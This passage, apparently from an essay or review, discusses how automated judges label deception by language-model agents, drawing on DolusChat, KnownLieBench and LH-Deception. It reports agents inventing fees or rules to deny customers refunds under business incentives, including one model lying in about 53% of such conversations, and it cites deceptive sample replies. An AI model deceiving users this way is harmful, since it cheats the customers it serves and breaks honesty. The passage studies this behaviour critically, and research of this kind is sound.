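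The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then picks out twelve details of the conversation, including any false claim and its exact words. Ordinary software turns these details into labels, and counts a lie only if it finds the quoted words in the agent's lines. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 from five candidates by comparing each candidate's labels with the human labels on their 60 transcripts. A judge had to reach the minimum kappa of 0.70 on each half and have no more than 15% of its lie labels rejected. GPT-5.1 passed, with a pooled kappa of 0.815 and 9.3% of its lie labels rejected.

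The test was fairly small for such precise thresholds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same pooled kappa, 0.811, but failed because it scored 0.638 on one half and 1.000 on the other. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only two judges that passed, still gave different results. When the researchers regraded conversations from three models, the two judges' deception rates differed by 5.4 percentage points on average, even without Haiku's unreadable outputs. Two of the judges that failed were closer to GPT-5.1. All the judges found that models lied more when told to lie than when they only had an incentive to.

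The neutral question shows only that the model could work out what the customer was entitled to, not that it knew an invented fee or deadline was false. The agent disclosed the remedy at some point in about a third of the conversations in which it lied under incentive alone. Excluding these conversations lowers the deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7%, but the ranking of the models stays broadly the same.

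DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples, supplies both the facts and the labels. Each example contains background information for an assistant, a user's question, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) checked their judge, GPT-4o, on one reply from each of 50 examples. A single annotator labelled the replies without seeing the dataset's labels. The judge and the annotator agreed on 86% of the replies (95% interval 76% to 94%), with a kappa of 0.72.

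The judge and the annotator therefore disagreed on seven replies. DolusChat has its own labels, so the researchers could have said which of the two was wrong each time, but they report only how well the two matched each other, as most such studies do.

Even in DolusChat, where the creators fixed the facts, some labels are more firmly settled than others. In one example, new irrigation units have raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, and the reply labelled deceptive claims almost 50%, which is false whatever one's view of deception. In another, a company has accidentally sent a sensitive diplomatic email to a journalist. Its security chief asks which threats to prioritise, and the reply labelled deceptive recommends system updates and staff training without mentioning the email. Someone who thinks that only false statements deceive would reject this label without disputing any of the facts.

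Under the judge's instructions, leaving out important details can be deceptive. But the instructions also give an example of a truthful reply in which an assistant refuses to say whether a virtual reality system is safe, although an internal memo reports that 5% of users had hallucinations. Presumably the reply counts as truthful because the assistant openly declines to answer. This distinction is sensible, but it can't be derived from the facts in the memo.

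Cai and colleagues show in more detail where people disagree when they have the same facts. Two specialists in language-model deception labelled responses to 600 scenarios, using a protocol that covered three types of deception: falsification (inventing facts), concealment (leaving out material risks) and equivocation (using vague language to hide problems). Their agreement on the responses (kappa) was 0.836 overall but only 0.554 for education. Education scenarios made up a fifth of the total but accounted for 26 of the 49 disagreements. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling equivocation from the simplification that teaching requires.

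Suppose a chatbot tells a ten-year-old that plants breathe in carbon dioxide and breathe out oxygen. Two raters may both know that plants also use oxygen and that the chatbot has this information, but still disagree about whether it misled the child. Testing the child could show whether she now has a false belief about plants. If she does, the raters still have to decide whether a teacher's simplification counts as deception. The two specialists settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show that education was harder to judge.

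### Belief and intent in a language model

Coleman and Kay's participants gave most weight to what the speaker believes, and it is controversial whether a language model believes anything.

There is a reasonable case that models have something like beliefs. If a model answers a neutral question correctly and relies on the same information in other tasks, we can predict its behaviour by treating it as believing the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite research that uses a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, to separate true statements from false ones. Their own simple detectors, trained on this activity, distinguish DolusChat's truthful replies from its deceptive ones very well.

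A sceptic can answer that the neutral question shows only what the model writes in a different conversation. Once the prompt contains a customer and a sales target, the model may never retrieve the correct answer, so there may be no moment at which it believes one thing and writes another. KnownLieBench looked for such a moment in two models by measuring, across 16 specially written scenarios, how strongly their internal states favoured "yes" over "no" on whether a customer was entitled to a remedy. Honest and deceptive instructions gave similar readings when the customer asked the question, but the deceptive instructions lowered the readings when the model was about to answer. KnownLieBench rightly warns against treating these readings as direct measures of belief or intent. The deceptive instructions told the models to deny the remedy, so the lower readings may show only that they were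 about to write "no".

Whether a model intends to deceive is open to a similar dispute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about 53% of scored conversations when it had a business incentive, and in about 2% when it had none. Ignorance can't easily explain this difference, and in a human employee we would take it as good evidence of an aim to influence what the customer believes. But the model may only be imitating how company representatives talk when their employer wants to cut costs, without any such aim.

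To tell these apart, researchers could test whether a model adapts to what its listener knows, for example whether it stops calling a wet basement dry when talking to a surveyor who has read the inspection report. KnownLieBench varied how much its simulated customers trusted the agent, and the average deception rate under incentive alone stayed at 24% to 25%. This is only slight evidence for the imitation account, because the agents had to infer the customer's trust from the conversation and may have made their false claims before the customer showed any doubt.

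Some false statements don't look like attempts to mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example in which a small model replies to a director who hopes for good results from a staff wellness programme. The programme had reduced stress by 15%, but the model wrote that it "hasn't achieved the desired 15% reduction". The reply was labelled "deceptive", presumably by GPT-4o, although it makes the results look worse than the director hoped and reads as confused. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception over long interactions, distinguishes falsification from hallucination, a model's unintended production of false statements. Its judge reached a kappa of 0.732 against labels from three experts on 155 rounds of conversation. This is respectable agreement, but experts who read a conversation also have to infer what the model knew.

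Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by checking how an answer represents the facts instead of looking for intent. As a result, a confused answer and a deliberate falsehood can get the same score. A team could instead report that a model made claims it had contradicted when asked neutrally, and that it did so mainly when there was a business reason to make them. People who think that only conscious beings have intentions would still refuse to call this deception. More such results wouldn't change their minds, because they already accept that the model behaves this way.

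### Which outcomes count as harm

To say that an answer harmed someone, a researcher needs an outcome, evidence that the answer caused it, a person it affected, and a baseline against which that person is worse off. Experiments are good at finding outcomes and causes, but they don't supply the baseline.

In a refund case modeled on KnownLieBench, a customer wants to return $80 headphones, and the store's policy entitles her to a refund to her card. The agent invents a rule about opened packages and gives her store credit instead. The benchmark's software records the agent's action, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own account. Suppose the credit is worth $60 to her because she rarely shops there, and she could have sold the headphones for $40. Before the store had an automated agent, half of its customers got a full refund by phone, and the other half gave up and kept their headphones.

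| Baseline | What she would have had | What she has | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund in the policy | $80 | $60 | −$20 |
| Never contacting the store | $40 | $60 | +$20 |
| The old phone service, on average | $60 | $60 | $0 |

Nobody disputes the figures in the table, but whether the agent harmed her, helped her or made no difference depends on the baseline. KnownLieBench uses the written policy. That seems right for a customer's complaint, since she can fairly expect the store to follow its own rules. But a manager deciding whether to bring back the phone service has good reason to compare the agent with that service instead.

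The table also leaves out everything except money. The customer may have spent an hour arguing or felt stupid for opening the box, and someone has to decide whether these count as harm. The result also depends on whose outcomes the researcher includes. The store keeps the $80, and if it passes some of the saving on to other customers, adding up everyone's gains and losses could leave no net harm.

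The same words can also have different outcomes for different people. Among the 11 models that lied most often in KnownLieBench, about 18% of lies told under incentive alone succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones, although the models lied about equally often to both. In most of the benchmark's areas, a lie succeeded only if the customer failed to detect it and didn't get the remedy. The customers were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for people. But a judge that reads only the agent's words can at best estimate the risk of harm, because the loss depends partly on the listener.

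A complaint about headphones has an obvious baseline in the store's policy, but a humiliating joke usually has no such baseline. A researcher could measure how upset the target was a week later, but would still have to decide whether to compare that with how she felt before the joke or with how she would have felt after an ordinary day of teasing at school.

### From constructed cases to natural ones

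Success on constructed cases may not carry over to natural ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on DolusChat's prewritten replies and tested them on replies that a model had written itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a detector set to catch nearly all the deception also flagged more than half of the truthful replies. These detectors use a model's internal activity, so a judge that reads text might do better.

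But judges that read text can also fail to transfer. Cai and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen deceptive item higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own method fell from 0.935 on single responses to 0.654 on conversations of several turns from another benchmark. The score for simply asking a model whether the text was deceptive fell from 0.899 to 0.399, worse than guessing. There were only 47 of these conversations, and their labels came from the other benchmark rather than from the two specialists. The drops may therefore reflect a different idea of deception as well as harder material.

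Natural conversations are also likely to contain less deception than constructed ones, which makes a judge's positive labels less reliable. Suppose a judge flags 95% of deceptive conversations and 5% of honest ones. If 500 of 1,000 constructed conversations are deceptive, it flags 475 of those and 25 honest ones, so 5% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of 1,000 natural conversations are deceptive, then at the same error rates it flags 19 of those and 49 honest ones, so 72% of its flags are wrong and a company that relied on them would mostly investigate honest assistants.

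The relevant facts may also lie outside the text. In *LH-Deception*, a judge that could read the whole history of an interaction found more deception, and more serious deception, than one that saw a single step. *LH-Deception* treats this as support for using the whole history. The history plausibly exposed contradictions, but a judge could also find more deception because a long record gives it more to be suspicious of. Testing judges on constructed histories with known contradictions would show which explanation is right.

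A company could choose natural conversations at random, without looking at the judge's scores, and reconstruct the facts from system logs, inspection reports and interviews with buyers. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the judge still catches the kinds of false claim it caught in constructed cases. If the house transcript came up in the sample, the company could find out what the assistant had read, what it said when asked neutrally about the basement, and what the buyer believed when she made her offer. Those facts would not settle whether leaving out the water counts as deception.
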